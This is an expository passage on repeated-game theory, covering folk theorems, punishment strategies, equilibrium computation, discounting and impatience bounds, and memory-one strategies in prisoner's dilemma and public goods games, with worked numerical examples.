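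1. Choose target payoffs that are a weighted average of payoffs from single rounds. Giving equal weight to "all five contribute" and "only the first four contribute" yields 0.8 for each of the first four players and 0.175 for the fifth. Everyone then gets more than their minmax payoff of 0.
2. Find a schedule that produces the target. Here, the first four players contribute in every round and the fifth in every other round.
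3. If anyone departs from the schedule, hold that player to their minmax payoff forever. Here, the others do so by defecting.

If the players care about average payoff, anyone who departs from the schedule ends up with 0, so nobody gains by it. With discounting, the one-round gain from defecting also counts. The fifth player is most tempted to defect when it is their turn to contribute. From that point, keeping to the schedule is worth (−0.25 + 0.6δ)/(1 + δ), while defecting is worth 0.6(1 − δ). Keeping to the schedule is better for the fifth player when δ is above about 0.79, and a lower δ is enough for the other four.

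The calculation is simpler when a player gets the same payoff v in every round. Suppose they could get d in one round by departing from the schedule, and would then get m a round during the punishment. Departing doesn't pay if

v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δm, or equivalently δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − m).

Whenever v is greater than m, some δ below 1 meets this condition.

Fudenberg and Maskin replace the schedule with a random signal that everyone can see, such as a coin toss before each round. Without it, the players may only get close to the target, because each outcome has to occur a whole number of times and earlier rounds count for more.

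### Making the threats credible

This construction gives a Nash equilibrium, but not always a subgame-perfect one, because holding a player to their minmax payoff may also hurt the punishers. Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein found a solution for players who don't discount. The punishment lasts only long enough to wipe out the offender's gain, and anyone who fails to carry it out is punished in turn, as is anyone who fails to punish that player, and so on. With discounting, this chain of threats can fail because each punishment may have to be more severe than the last, and discounting limits how much harm even an endless punishment can do.

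James Friedman's version of the theorem avoids the problem. After any departure, the players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game, which nobody has a reason to leave. This threat can sustain any feasible payoffs that everyone prefers to that equilibrium's. In a prisoner's dilemma, the strategy is grim trigger.

Friedman's version is enough for dilemmas in which universal defection already gives everyone their minmax payoff, since no punishment could be harsher.

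In other games, the minmax payoff can be lower than anything a player gets in a stage-game equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the theorem to these games. With two players, each holds the other to their minmax payoff for a set number of rounds after a departure, and then they return to the schedule. With three or more, it may be impossible to punish everyone at once, so the group has to single out the offender and reward the punishers:

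1. Everyone follows the schedule.
2. If a player departs from it, the others hold that player to their minmax payoff for a set number of rounds.
3. The group then adopts a new schedule that gives each punisher a small bonus but gives the offender none.
4. If a punisher departs from the punishment, the process starts again with that punisher as the target.

A punisher who refuses to punish is therefore punished and loses the bonus. This works only if the group can reward some players without rewarding the offender equally. Fudenberg and Maskin's "full dimensionality" condition ensures this by requiring the feasible payoffs to form a region with as many dimensions as there are players. The five-player public goods game meets the condition.

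A three-player matching game shows what can go wrong without it. Each player chooses one of two moves, and all three get 1 if they choose the same move and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different moves, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium with discounting gives a player less than 1/4. However the players randomise, at least two of them choose the same move with probability at least 1/2, so the third can choose that move and get at least 1/4 in that round. If w is the payoff in the worst equilibrium, the third player could get at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw. That can't exceed w in equilibrium, so w must be at least 1/4.

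This is true for every δ below 1, but without discounting, payoffs as low as 0 are possible. The limit as players become very patient can therefore differ from the case without discounting. Fudenberg and Maskin call the games where this happens "quite degenerate".

### How much patience a large group needs

Suppose n players use grim trigger in a public goods game that multiplies contributions by r. If everyone contributes, each gets r − 1 a round. A player who defects gets r(n − 1)/n once, from the other players' contributions, and 0 from then on. Contributing is at least as good if

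r − 1 ≥ (1 − δ)·r(n − 1)/n, which simplifies to δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

For r = 2, the threshold is 0.375 with five players and approaches 1/r = 0.5 as the group grows. The table compares this case with a smaller multiplier and with a game in which each contributed unit returns 0.4 to every player regardless of group size, so r = 0.4n.

| Players | r = 2 | r = 1.2 | r = 0.4n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.792 | 0.375 |
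| 10 | 0.444 | 0.815 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.832 | 0.015 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0 |

With r = 2, a larger group makes defection only slightly more tempting. The gain from keeping one unit rises from 0.6 towards 1, while the loss when cooperation collapses stays at 1 a round. In the last column, each player's contribution also creates more total value as the group grows, so players lose more when cooperation collapses.

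The formula assumes that everyone sees every defection and nobody makes mistakes. If each of 100 players has a 1% chance of defecting by accident in any round, at least one will do so in about 63% of rounds. Grim trigger would then end cooperation almost immediately, however patient the players were.

When payoffs are uneven, the player with the most reason to defect sets the threshold. If the fifth player gets 0.25 from each contributed unit and the others get 0.4, the fifth needs a δ of at least 0.75, twice the others' threshold. If the fifth gets 0.2 or less, no amount of patience makes contributing every round worthwhile for them, and the group needs a schedule like the one above.

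### What no longer matters

Grim trigger is an equilibrium for any δ above the threshold. Patient players can also use much milder punishments. In the standard five-player game with r = 2, two rounds of universal defection are enough to deter a player if δ is at least about 0.42, and one round is enough if δ is at least 0.6.

The order of outcomes matters less too. Suppose all five players alternate together between contributing and defecting. At δ = 0.5, their normalised payoff is 0.667 if they contribute first and 0.333 if they defect first. At δ = 0.99, the two payoffs are 0.5025 and 0.4975. A modeller who assumes very patient players can therefore ignore the order and consider only how often each outcome occurs.

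The discount factor doesn't have to be constant. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, points out that the discount rate and the chance of the game ending can vary over time, as long as both stay low enough. But the theorem doesn't apply if the chance of ending rises towards 1, as a person's risk of dying eventually does.

### Almost anything can be an equilibrium

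The folk theorem allows so many outcomes that it hardly narrows down what the players will do. In the two-player game with Axelrod's payoffs, patient players can both average 3, or one can average almost 4.33 while the other gets barely more than 1. In the unequal outcome, the better-off player defects while the other cooperates in nearly two-thirds of the rounds, and both cooperate in the rest. The exploited player accepts this because the alternative is permanent mutual defection.

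In the five-player game, one player can defect forever while the other four contribute. The contributors get 0.6 each and the free rider gets 1.6. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5 and everyone defects forever once a contributor stops. Any of the five players could be the free rider. If δ is at least 0.75, there are also equilibria with two free riders.

Observing the players for a while doesn't help much either. Rasmusen proves that in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, any finite sequence of moves can be the start of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Suppose one of the five players contributes alone for ten rounds, losing 0.6 each time, and then everyone contributes forever. If anyone deviates, everyone defects forever. The lone contributor does best to follow the plan if δ^10 is at least 0.375, so δ must be at least about 0.907.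 For 100 rounds of lone contributions, δ must be at least about 0.99.

The lone contributor can get less than their minmax payoff in each of those early rounds because that payoff is a minimum for the whole game, not for each round. Rasmusen concludes that a modeller must show that a favoured outcome is an equilibrium and also explain why the players would choose it over the other equilibria.

One way to choose between equilibria is to assume that the game is finite and that the players slightly doubt each other's rationality. Specific models of this kind often have far fewer equilibria. But Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the result depends on what kind of irrationality the players suspect. By varying that kind, a modeller can approximate any payoffs the folk theorem allows, even if the chance of irrationality is tiny.

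### A hundred players in hell

*Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (jessicata, 2023), a LessWrong post, shows how bad an equilibrium can be. In each round, 100 players each choose a number from 30 to 100, and the average becomes the temperature in degrees Celsius for everyone. All of them prefer it cooler. In a single round, each player does best by choosing 30 whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 30. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, this is also the best outcome for the group.

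*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* describes a rule that can keep the players in the repeated game stuck at 99 degrees. Everyone must choose 99 in the first round. After that, the required number is 99 if everyone chose the required number in the previous round, and 100 otherwise.

A player who chooses 30 instead of 99 cools the first round to 98.31 degrees, but the others then choose 100. If the player keeps choosing 30, the temperature stays at 99.3. If the player obeys the rule again, everyone has one round at 100 degrees before returning to 99. Disobeying once therefore makes one round 0.69 degrees cooler and the next 1 degree hotter, which isn't worth it if δ is above 0.69. Disobeying during the punishment makes that round 0.7 degrees cooler but prolongs the punishment, making the next round 1 degree hotter. The rule is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least 0.7.

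*Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* uses a permanent punishment instead. This is a Nash equilibrium, but as a reader points out in a comment, it isn't subgame-perfect. Once the punishment starts, the others will choose 100 forever, so each player would rather choose 30.

Friedman's version of the folk theorem doesn't cover this equilibrium, because nobody prefers 99 degrees to the single-round result. The game doesn't meet Fudenberg and Maskin's condition either, since all players always get the same payoff as each other. Meeting the condition guarantees that the theorem holds, but some games that don't meet it still have a wide range of equilibria.

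Repetition can't make players this much worse off in the public goods game, because they already get their minmax payoff when everyone defects in a single round. In the hell game, the minmax payoff corresponds to 99.3 degrees, far worse than the 30 degrees of the single-round equilibrium.

*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* argues that the arrangement is not robust, because two players are enough to break it. If both choose 30 forever, the temperature falls to 98.6 degrees even while everyone else chooses 100. Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out because it requires only that no player can gain by departing alone. If the rule required 80 degrees instead of 99, at least 29 players would have to depart together to gain from it. Universal defection in the five-player public goods game has a similar weakness, because any three players who contributed in every round would get 0.2 each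 instead of 0.

How players would get into such an equilibrium is another question. A reader of *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* ran a simulation in which players began with random strategies from a list of four, including the hell rule. Players tended to switch to strategies that had earned more, and in all ten runs everyone ended up choosing 30. The simulation didn't test whether players who started in the hell equilibrium would escape it.

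### Finding equilibrium payoffs at a fixed discount factor

If the players aren't patient enough for the folk theorem to apply, a modeller has to find the equilibrium payoffs for their particular δ. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published the standard method in 1990. It relies on the fact that in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the payoffs that players expect from the next round onwards must be equilibrium payoffs too. For players who don't randomise, the method works as follows:

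1. Start with a set W that contains every feasible combination of payoffs.
2. Take an outcome of the stage game and a combination w from W, which the players will get from the next round onwards if nobody departs. A player who does depart will get their lowest payoff in W.
3. Check that no player gains by departing. For each player, this means (1 − δ)u + δw ≥ (1 − δ)d + δ·(lowest payoff in W), where u is the player's payoff from the outcome and d is the most they could get in that round by changing their move.
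4. Do this for every outcome and every w. The values of (1 − δ)u + δw that pass the check form the new W. Repeat until W stops changing.

The five-player game with r = 2 can be solved by hand if all five players make the same move after every history. Their payoffs are then always equal, so W is a set of numbers between 0 and 1.

| Step | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
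| After one pass | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 and 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| After two passes | 0 to 0.09 | 0 to 0.25, 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 and 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0 to 1 |

At δ = 0.5, players will contribute only if their normalised payoff from the next round onwards is at least 0.6. The only equilibrium that gives them this much has everyone contributing forever. The group can therefore delay cooperation for any number of rounds, with each round of delay halving the payoff, but can't interrupt it once it has started. When δ is at least about 0.615, every payoff from 0 to 1 is possible. Here, the folk theorem describes the players' payoffs exactly even if they aren't especially patient.

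Without the symmetry assumption, W has a dimension for each player and can have a complicated shape. A 2003 algorithm by Kenneth Judd and colleagues approximates W, but only for pure strategies. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* removes that restriction. Its algorithm starts with a hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) that contains all the equilibrium payoffs. It then repeatedly splits this into smaller hypercubes and discards those that can't contain equilibrium payoffs.

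The algorithm can also produce the strategies as finite automata. A 1988 theorem by Ehud Kalai and William Stanford shows that such automata can approximate the payoffs of any subgame-perfect equilibrium as closely as desired, if we allow players a small incentive to deviate.

The work grows quickly with the number of players, n. Dividing each player's range of payoffs into 100 parts gives 10,000 small hypercubes for two players, 10 billion for five and 10^40 for twenty. Discarding large hypercubes early avoids many of these, but each test still involves the 2^n possible outcomes of a round.

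### The problem of hitting an exact payoff

Approximations can't always show whether players can get exactly a given payoff. Even if we ignore incentives, this question leads to an unsolved problem. Given a discount factor, two possible payoffs per round and a target, is there an infinite sequence of the two payoffs whose discounted sum is exactly the target?

*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Boker, Henzinger and Otop, 2025) shows that when δ is at least 1/2, every target between the lowest and highest possible totals is achievable. With payoffs of 0 and 1 and δ = 0.5, the payoff sequence that reaches a target is the normalised target written in binary. For example, 0.625 is 0.101 in binary, so the players get 1, 0, 1 and then 0 forever.

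When δ is below 1/2, some totals between the smallest and largest are impossible, and no target has more than one solution. A computer can build the sequence one round at a time, tracking the total still needed from later rounds. If that total goes out of range, there is no solution. If it returns to an earlier value, the sequence repeats and the computer has found a solution. But the process might never end. Boker, Henzinger and Otop solved the problem for finite or eventually repeating sequences, and for any δ of the form 1/n, where n is a whole number.

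Patience doesn't always make the problem easy when only some sequences of moves are acceptable. If the payoff must be 0 in every second round, for example, a problem with δ = 2/3 becomes one with δ = 4/9, which is below 1/2. The need to prevent defection also rules out many sequences. In the symmetric five-player example at δ = 0.5, sequences of moves can produce every payoff from 0 to 1, but only 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on are equilibrium payoffs.

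*The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general problem was still open in September 2026. The paper solves a version in which a random process with finitely many states generates the payoffs, and the task is to calculate the probability of hitting the target. This version covers a repeated game in which every player uses a known finite automaton, even if the automata randomise.

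*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) studies games in which players move around a network and collect payoffs on the way. With discounting, deciding whether there is a Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is at least as hard as the target problem, which is still open, so nobody knows whether an algorithm can always give an answer. With average payoffs, the question is NP-complete for both kinds of equilibrium, so an algorithm can always answer it, though it may be slow.

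Brice's proof for Nash equilibrium uses a game in which one player makes every choice but always gets 0. Every strategy is therefore an equilibrium, and deciding whether another player can get exactly the target is the same as solving the target problem. A repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such player and no network to move around, so the proof doesn't show that the dilemma is equally hard. Modellers can also usually accept a small margin of error, which removes the difficulty from the target problem because payoffs after a certain round are too small to matter.

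### Equilibria that work for all patient players

With average payoffs, we don't need to know δ exactly, but mistakes in any finite number of rounds don't affect a player's payoff. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) keep discounting and study Blackwell equilibria, which are sets of strategies that remain equilibria for every δ above some threshold. They are named after David Blackwell, who introduced a similar idea for Markov decision processes in 1962.

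When everyone can see all past moves, requiring a Blackwell equilibrium excludes very little in a prisoner's dilemma, so the problem of too many equilibria remains. In the five-player game, grim trigger qualifies because it is an equilibrium for every δ from 0.375 up. The equilibrium with one permanent free rider also qualifies because it holds for every δ from 0.5 up.

The requirement does exclude strategies that depend on an exact balance between present and future payoffs. Suppose an equilibrium requires a player to choose at random between two moves, one of which earns 1 more point in the current round. The player will randomise only if the other move earns a future reward with a discounted value of exactly 1 point. If the reward comes in the next round, it must be 1.11 points at δ = 0.9 but 1.01 at δ = 0.99, so no fixed reward works for both.

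This matters in games where the harshest punishment requires the punishers to randomise. In a Blackwell equilibrium, they can randomise only between moves that give them the same payoff in the current round. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem that uses a minmax payoff adjusted for this restriction. In the public goods game, the punishers defect without randomising, so the adjustment makes no difference.

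The requirement excludes more when players can't see each other's moves. In one of Cavounidis and colleagues' examples, two players see only a public signal, such as a market price, which is high with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. A low price must sometimes trigger punishment even when nobody has defected, so the players can't get the full benefit of cooperation, however patient they are.

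If the players don't randomise, the most they can both get is 1. Randomising raises this to about 1.04, because occasional defections make the price a better indicator of what the other player did. But cooperating and defecting earn different payoffs in the current round, so the players will randomise only if future rewards exactly make up the difference. No Blackwell equilibrium can achieve this gain.

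Cavounidis and colleagues prove that in every Blackwell equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every round if each sees only a private, noisy signal of what the other did and the errors in the two signals are independent.

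## Assuming impatient players: when the future can be cut off or ignored

Repeated games between patient players can have so many equilibria that the theory barely narrows down what the players will do. This difficulty disappears when players are impatient enough. If the discount factor is low enough, no later reward can make up for what a player gives up by cooperating now, so always defecting is the best response to whatever the other players do.

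### How low the discount factor must be

With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating costs a player 2 points in the current round if the opponent cooperates and 1 point if the opponent defects. The opponent might reward it later. But nobody can get more than 5 in a later round, and a player who always defects never gets less than 1, so the reward is worth at most 4 points a round. In total, that is 4δ/(1 − δ) from the current round's point of view. Defecting is therefore at least as good against every opponent if

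1 ≥ 4δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≤ 1/5.

This bound is exact, because at any higher δ there is an opponent against whom always defecting is a mistake. This opponent defects in the first round, then cooperates forever if the player cooperated in that round and defects forever if not, regardless of the player's later moves. Cooperating once and then always defecting earns 5δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 1/(1 − δ) from always defecting when δ is above 1/5.

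Comparing only a few familiar strategies can make always defecting look better than it is. *Repeated Games* gives an example with δ = 1/4 in which each player can always cooperate, always defect or use grim trigger, and always defecting is the best reply to all three. But against the opponent above, it earns a normalised payoff of 1, while cooperating once and then defecting earns 1.25.

In the five-player public goods game, contributing always costs 0.6. A permanent defector gets between 0 and 1.6 a round, so always defecting is infallible if 0.6 ≥ 1.6δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≤ 3/11 (about 0.27). For n players and a multiplier of r, the bound is

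δ ≤ (n − r)/(n − r + r(n − 1)).

| Players | r = 2 | r = 1.2 | r = 0.4n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.273 | 0.442 | 0.273 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.449 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.331 | 0.454 | 0.015 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.455 | 0 |

In the last column, each contribution returns 0.4 to every player regardless of group size. A player in a large group therefore has so much to gain from the others' cooperation that almost any concern for the future could make contributing worthwhile.

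When payoffs are uneven, each player has their own bound. To find it, a modeller needs the least the player can give up by cooperating instead of defecting in a round, the player's highest payoff, and their lowest payoff from defecting. The modeller can find all three in one pass through the payoff table, which holds about 21 million numbers for 20 players, without examining any strategies.

One player's impatience can also determine what the others do. Suppose again that the fifth player gets only 0.15 from each contributed unit, while the other four get 0.4. Contributing costs the fifth player 0.85 and can bring them at most 0.6 in each later round, so defection is infallible for them up to δ = 0.586. For the others, defection is infallible only up to δ = 3/11, so at δ = 0.3 it is not. But once they realise that the fifth player will never contribute, the most each can gain from the others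 falls from 1.6 to 1.2 a round, which raises their bound to 1/3. Since 0.3 is below this bound, all five defect.

Nachbar uses a similar comparison for games in which no move is always at least as good as the others. If δ is low enough, a player becomes "effectively myopic" and chooses the move with the highest expected payoff in the current round. In matching pennies, this still requires predicting the opponent's next move. Impatience removes the need for prediction in a prisoner's dilemma only because defection is the better move whatever the other players do.

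### Cooperation between impatient players

In the two-player game, steady mutual cooperation requires δ to be at least 1/2. At lower values, players can still cooperate by taking turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now and 5 in the next round, and keeps alternating between the two, for a total of 5δ/(1 − δ²). If refusing leads to permanent mutual defection, taking turns is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/4.

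| Discount factor | Always defecting is best against everyone | Cooperation in equilibrium, without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Yes | None |
| Above 0.2 and below 0.25 | No | None |
| From 0.25 to just below 0.5 | No | Some, such as taking turns |
| 0.5 and above | No | Steady mutual cooperation is possible |

If the players don't randomise, mutual cooperation can't occur even once in equilibrium when δ is below 1/2. Either player could gain 2 points by defecting, so each would need a normalised payoff of more than 3 from the next round onwards to make cooperating worthwhile, and they can't both get that much. When δ is below 1/4, one player can't cooperate while the other defects either. The cooperator would need more than 4 from the next round onwards and the other player must get at least 1, but the two can get at most 5 between them in a round without mutual cooperation.

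### Looking a few rounds ahead

At higher discount factors, a player may still be able to ignore the distant future. Suppose a player plans only the next T rounds and chooses the moves with the highest discounted total payoff over that period. All later rounds have a total weight of δ^T in the normalised payoff, so ignoring them lowers the player's payoff by at most δ^T times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. The table shows how far ahead a player must look to keep this loss to at most 1% of that difference, or 0.05 points with Axelrod's payoffs.

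| δ | Rounds to look ahead | Sequences of moves to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 128 |
| 0.9 | 44 | about 1.8 × 10^13 |
| 0.99 | 459 | about 1.5 × 10^138 |

The last column assumes that the opponents use known programs that don't randomise. The player's own moves then determine the whole sequence of play, so there are 2^T possible sequences however many opponents there are. With 19 opponents and δ = 0.5, the player can face only 127 histories in the first seven rounds and has to calculate 2,413 opponent moves, 19 for each history. That is easy even if each program has ten internal states and the joint states are too numerous to list.

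If the opponents randomise, the player must also consider every combination of their moves. Seven rounds can then play out in about 34 billion ways with five players and about 10^42 ways with twenty.

At δ = 0.9, testing every sequence is impractical even against one opponent. Value iteration is much faster if the opponents' rules have few joint states, because it treats all histories that lead to the same joint state as one. It needs about 44 passes through the list of states.

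Looking too few rounds ahead can make a player miss a large reward. Fortnow and Whang's password opponent defects until the player makes a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the player defects. Suppose the password is ten cooperative moves in a row and δ = 0.9. Giving the password and then defecting earns a normalised payoff of 5 × 0.9^10, or about 1.74, compared with 1 for always defecting. A player who looks only ten rounds ahead sees the losses from giving the password but none of the later rewards, so it defects. The plan looks worthwhile only to a player who looks at least 16 rounds ahead.

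The opponent that made the bound of 1/5 exact works much like one with a one-move password. A password of k cooperative moves is worth giving if δ^k is above 1/5, which means up to 15 moves at δ = 0.9 and only two at δ = 0.5.

### Computing a response that is nearly best

As Nachbar and Zame showed, a program may be unable to play an exact best response. But it can get as close to the best payoff as the player likes:

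1. Choose an acceptable loss and calculate how many rounds, T, the player must look ahead.
2. Run the opponents' programs against each of the 2^T possible sequences of moves.
3. Play the sequence with the highest discounted total, then defect forever.

The second step always finishes, because a program counts as a strategy only if it produces a move after every history. At δ = 0.9, the player needs to know only what happens within 44 rounds, not whether a move will ever lead to punishment.

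This plan is nearly best when judged from the start of the game, but it may do badly from round 45 onwards. Nachbar also considers strategies that stay nearly best after every history the player thinks possible. To play such a strategy, the player can make a new plan in each round and use only its first move. The small errors can then add up, multiplying the possible loss by as much as 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, the player must look 66 rounds ahead instead of 44 to keep the loss within 1%.

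The method also works if the player is unsure which program the opponent is using, provided that another program can list the possibilities and their probabilities. Nachbar points out that no such list can cover every computable strategy, because no program can list programs for all of them without including some that fail to produce a move. The method therefore doesn't work for a player who wants to allow for every computable opponent.

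The player must also know δ in advance. To keep the loss to 1%, the player must look ahead about 4.6/(1 − δ) rounds, a number that grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Fortnow and Whang found a fast opponent against which no single program stays within, say, 0.9 points of the best payoff for every δ close to 1. For any particular δ there is a program that stays that close, but a higher δ may require a different one.

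### When the assumption is reasonable

People are rarely impatient enough for defection to be infallible if the rounds are close together. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year would have a δ of 1/5 only if the rounds were about 33 years apart. A more plausible reason for such a low δ is a high chance that the game will end. If the players don't discount at all but each round has an 80% chance of being the last, δ is 1/5 and the game lasts 1.25 rounds on average. This could describe traders who are unlikely to meet again.

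In a short relationship with a known last round, defection throughout is the only Nash equilibrium outcome, as Rasmusen notes. But always defecting isn't always the best strategy, because patient players can do better against strategies such as tit for tat.

Patient players may also have reason to ignore the future if nobody can tell what any one of them did. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) studies games in which players see only noisy signals of past moves. It assumes that the signals satisfy differential privacy, meaning that one player's move barely changes the probability of any signal. In every equilibrium of the repeated game, players then play an approximate equilibrium of the stage game in each round. The paper argues that such signals arise naturally in many large groups.

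A public goods game with 100 players and r = 2 shows why. Contributing lowers a player's payoff in that round by 0.98, and each player's normalised payoff in later rounds is between 0 and 1.98 in equilibrium. Suppose everyone sees the same signal, and one player's move changes the probability of any set of signals by at most p. Contributing can then increase the value of later rounds by at most 1.98pδ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, this increase is less than 0.98 if p is below about 0.055, so nobody contributes. If the players could see every move, universal contribution would be an equilibrium at the same δ.

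The main drawback of assuming impatience is that it rules out the reciprocity that the repeated game was meant to explain. In the standard five-player game, a modeller who treats δ = 0.4 as "nearly zero" would predict universal defection and a payoff of 0, although grim trigger can sustain universal contribution and a payoff of 1. Observing universal defection doesn't prove that the players are impatient, because it is an equilibrium at every δ.

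Real players may also cooperate when the theory rules it out. With the payoffs in the experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, no strategy does better than always defecting if the chance of another round is at most 1/7, yet some participants cooperated even when that chance was 1/10.

### When thinking takes time

Players may also lose by taking a long time to decide. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) models this for one-round games. Each player chooses a program to select their move, and every step the program takes shrinks that player's payoff by a fixed proportion δ. After t steps, the payoff has been multiplied by (1 − δ)^t, so δ here is a discount rate, not a discount factor.

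In this model, a player with a faster computer is more patient. Suppose both players' payoffs halve every second, but the first player's computer performs a million steps a second and the second player's performs a trillion. Each step then reduces the first player's payoff by about a millionth and the second player's by about a trillionth.

Fortnow and Santhanam apply the model to a game in which Alice names a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Under standard game theory, Bob always wins, because the time he needs doesn't count. In the new model, if factoring takes so long that his payoff of 2 falls below 1, he does better to give up immediately and take 1.

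They prove that if typical large numbers are hard to factor, there is an equilibrium in which Alice names a long random number and Bob gives up. If factoring is easy, Bob wins in every equilibrium. Both results hold as the payoff players lose for each step of computing becomes very small, with Bob's loss per step shrinking faster than Alice's.

Their model can also create an equilibrium where none existed. In another game, two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins 100 points. Ordinarily this game has no equilibrium, because a player can always do better by naming a higher number. When payoffs shrink as the players compute, there is an equilibrium in which both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that their payoffs fall to 0. The general proof uses a cut-off like the one for look-ahead. Beyond a certain number of steps, so little of the payoff is left that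 the players can ignore longer computations.

Discounting payoffs for thinking time changes little in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because a program can choose to defect almost immediately. Fortnow and Santhanam prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many moves persists as the penalty for computing time approaches zero. They consider only non-negative payoffs, since a player facing a loss would benefit from delay. The public goods game would therefore need adjusting, because a lone contributor loses 0.6.

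In a repeated game, the same idea would limit how far ahead a player should look. A computer that tests a million sequences a second needs about one second to look 20 rounds ahead, but more than 200 days to look 44 ahead. At δ = 0.9, looking 21 rounds ahead instead of 20 lowers the maximum loss from about 12% of the payoff range to 11%. But it takes another second, which would halve the player's payoff if payoffs shrank as quickly as in the example of the two computers.

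## Assuming short memory: memory-one strategies for two and for many players

A modeller can limit how far back players look, just as assumptions about patience limit how far ahead they look. Usually, the modeller assumes that players use memory-one strategies, which react only to the outcome of the previous round. Examples are tit for tat, always defecting and grim trigger. Grim trigger qualifies because players who use it keep defecting once cooperation breaks down, so the previous round always shows the breakdown.

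### Four probabilities

A round of the two-player game has four possible outcomes: CC, CD, DC and DD, where C means cooperate, D means defect, and the player's own move comes first. A memory-one strategy consists of an opening move and the probability of cooperating after each outcome. With the probabilities listed in that order, tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0). The rule "win-stay, lose-shift" is (1, 0, 0, 1). With Axelrod's payoffs, it repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 and changes one that earned 0 or 1.

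When both players use memory-one strategies, each outcome determines the probabilities of the next. Suppose one player uses (0.8, 0.35, 0.35, 0) and the other tosses a coin in every round. After CC, the first player cooperates with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5, so the chance of another CC is 0.4. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Previous outcome | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
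|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CD | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| DC | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If M is this table, then v, the long-run shares of rounds that end in each outcome, satisfies vM = v. Here the solution is 7/48 each for CC and CD, and 17/48 each for DC and DD. The first player therefore averages (3 × 7 + 0 × 7 + 5 × 17 + 1 × 17)/48, or about 2.56, and the second averages about 1.52.

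The same table can be used with discounting. If v₀ lists the probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round and I is the identity matrix, the weights on the outcomes are v = (1 − δ)v₀(I − δM)⁻¹.

### How many rules there are

With n players, there are 2^(nm) possible records of the last m rounds. A deterministic rule picks a move for each record, so there are 2^(2^(nm)) such rules, not counting opening moves. If players notice only their own move and how many others cooperated in each round, the number of rules falls to 2^((2n)^m).

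| Players | Rounds remembered | Rules that track everyone's moves | Rules that only count cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 3 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 5 | 1 | about 4.3 billion | 1,024 |
| 5 | 2 | 2^1,024 | 2^100 |
| 20 | 1 | 2^1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

A modeller can examine every deterministic rule for five players if the rules remember only one round and track how many players cooperated, not which ones, but with two rounds of memory there are too many rules to examine.

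### Grouping players who behave alike

Computing payoffs is also harder in large groups. The transition table has 32 rows for five players and over a million for twenty. *State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shrinks the table for symmetric games in which many players share a strategy.

Their method groups all but one of the players by strategy, then records only the remaining player's move and the number of cooperators in each group. Suppose that in a five-player game, two of the grouped players use one strategy and two use another. The remaining player has two possible moves and each pair can contain 0, 1 or 2 cooperators, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 states instead of 32. In a game with n players, if k of the grouped players use the first strategy and the rest use the second, there are 2(k + 1)(n − k) states, which is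 at most 220 for 20 players.

Players with the same strategy and the same last move have the same chance of cooperating next, so binomial probabilities give the exact entries of the smaller table. Chen and colleagues report that one set of ten-player simulations took 7 hours with this method, compared with at least two weeks without it.

Clustering reduces the number of states most when the players use few strategies. Two are enough for many evolutionary models, in which a new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before another appears. With more strategies, the number of states grows faster, and if all 20 players use different ones, clustering does not reduce it at all.

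### Why longer memory often doesn't help

If all of a player's opponents use memory-one strategies, the player's planning problem has one state for each possible outcome of the previous round. Some best response depends only on that state, so it is a memory-one strategy. An equilibrium among memory-one strategies therefore remains an equilibrium when players may deviate to strategies with any length of memory.

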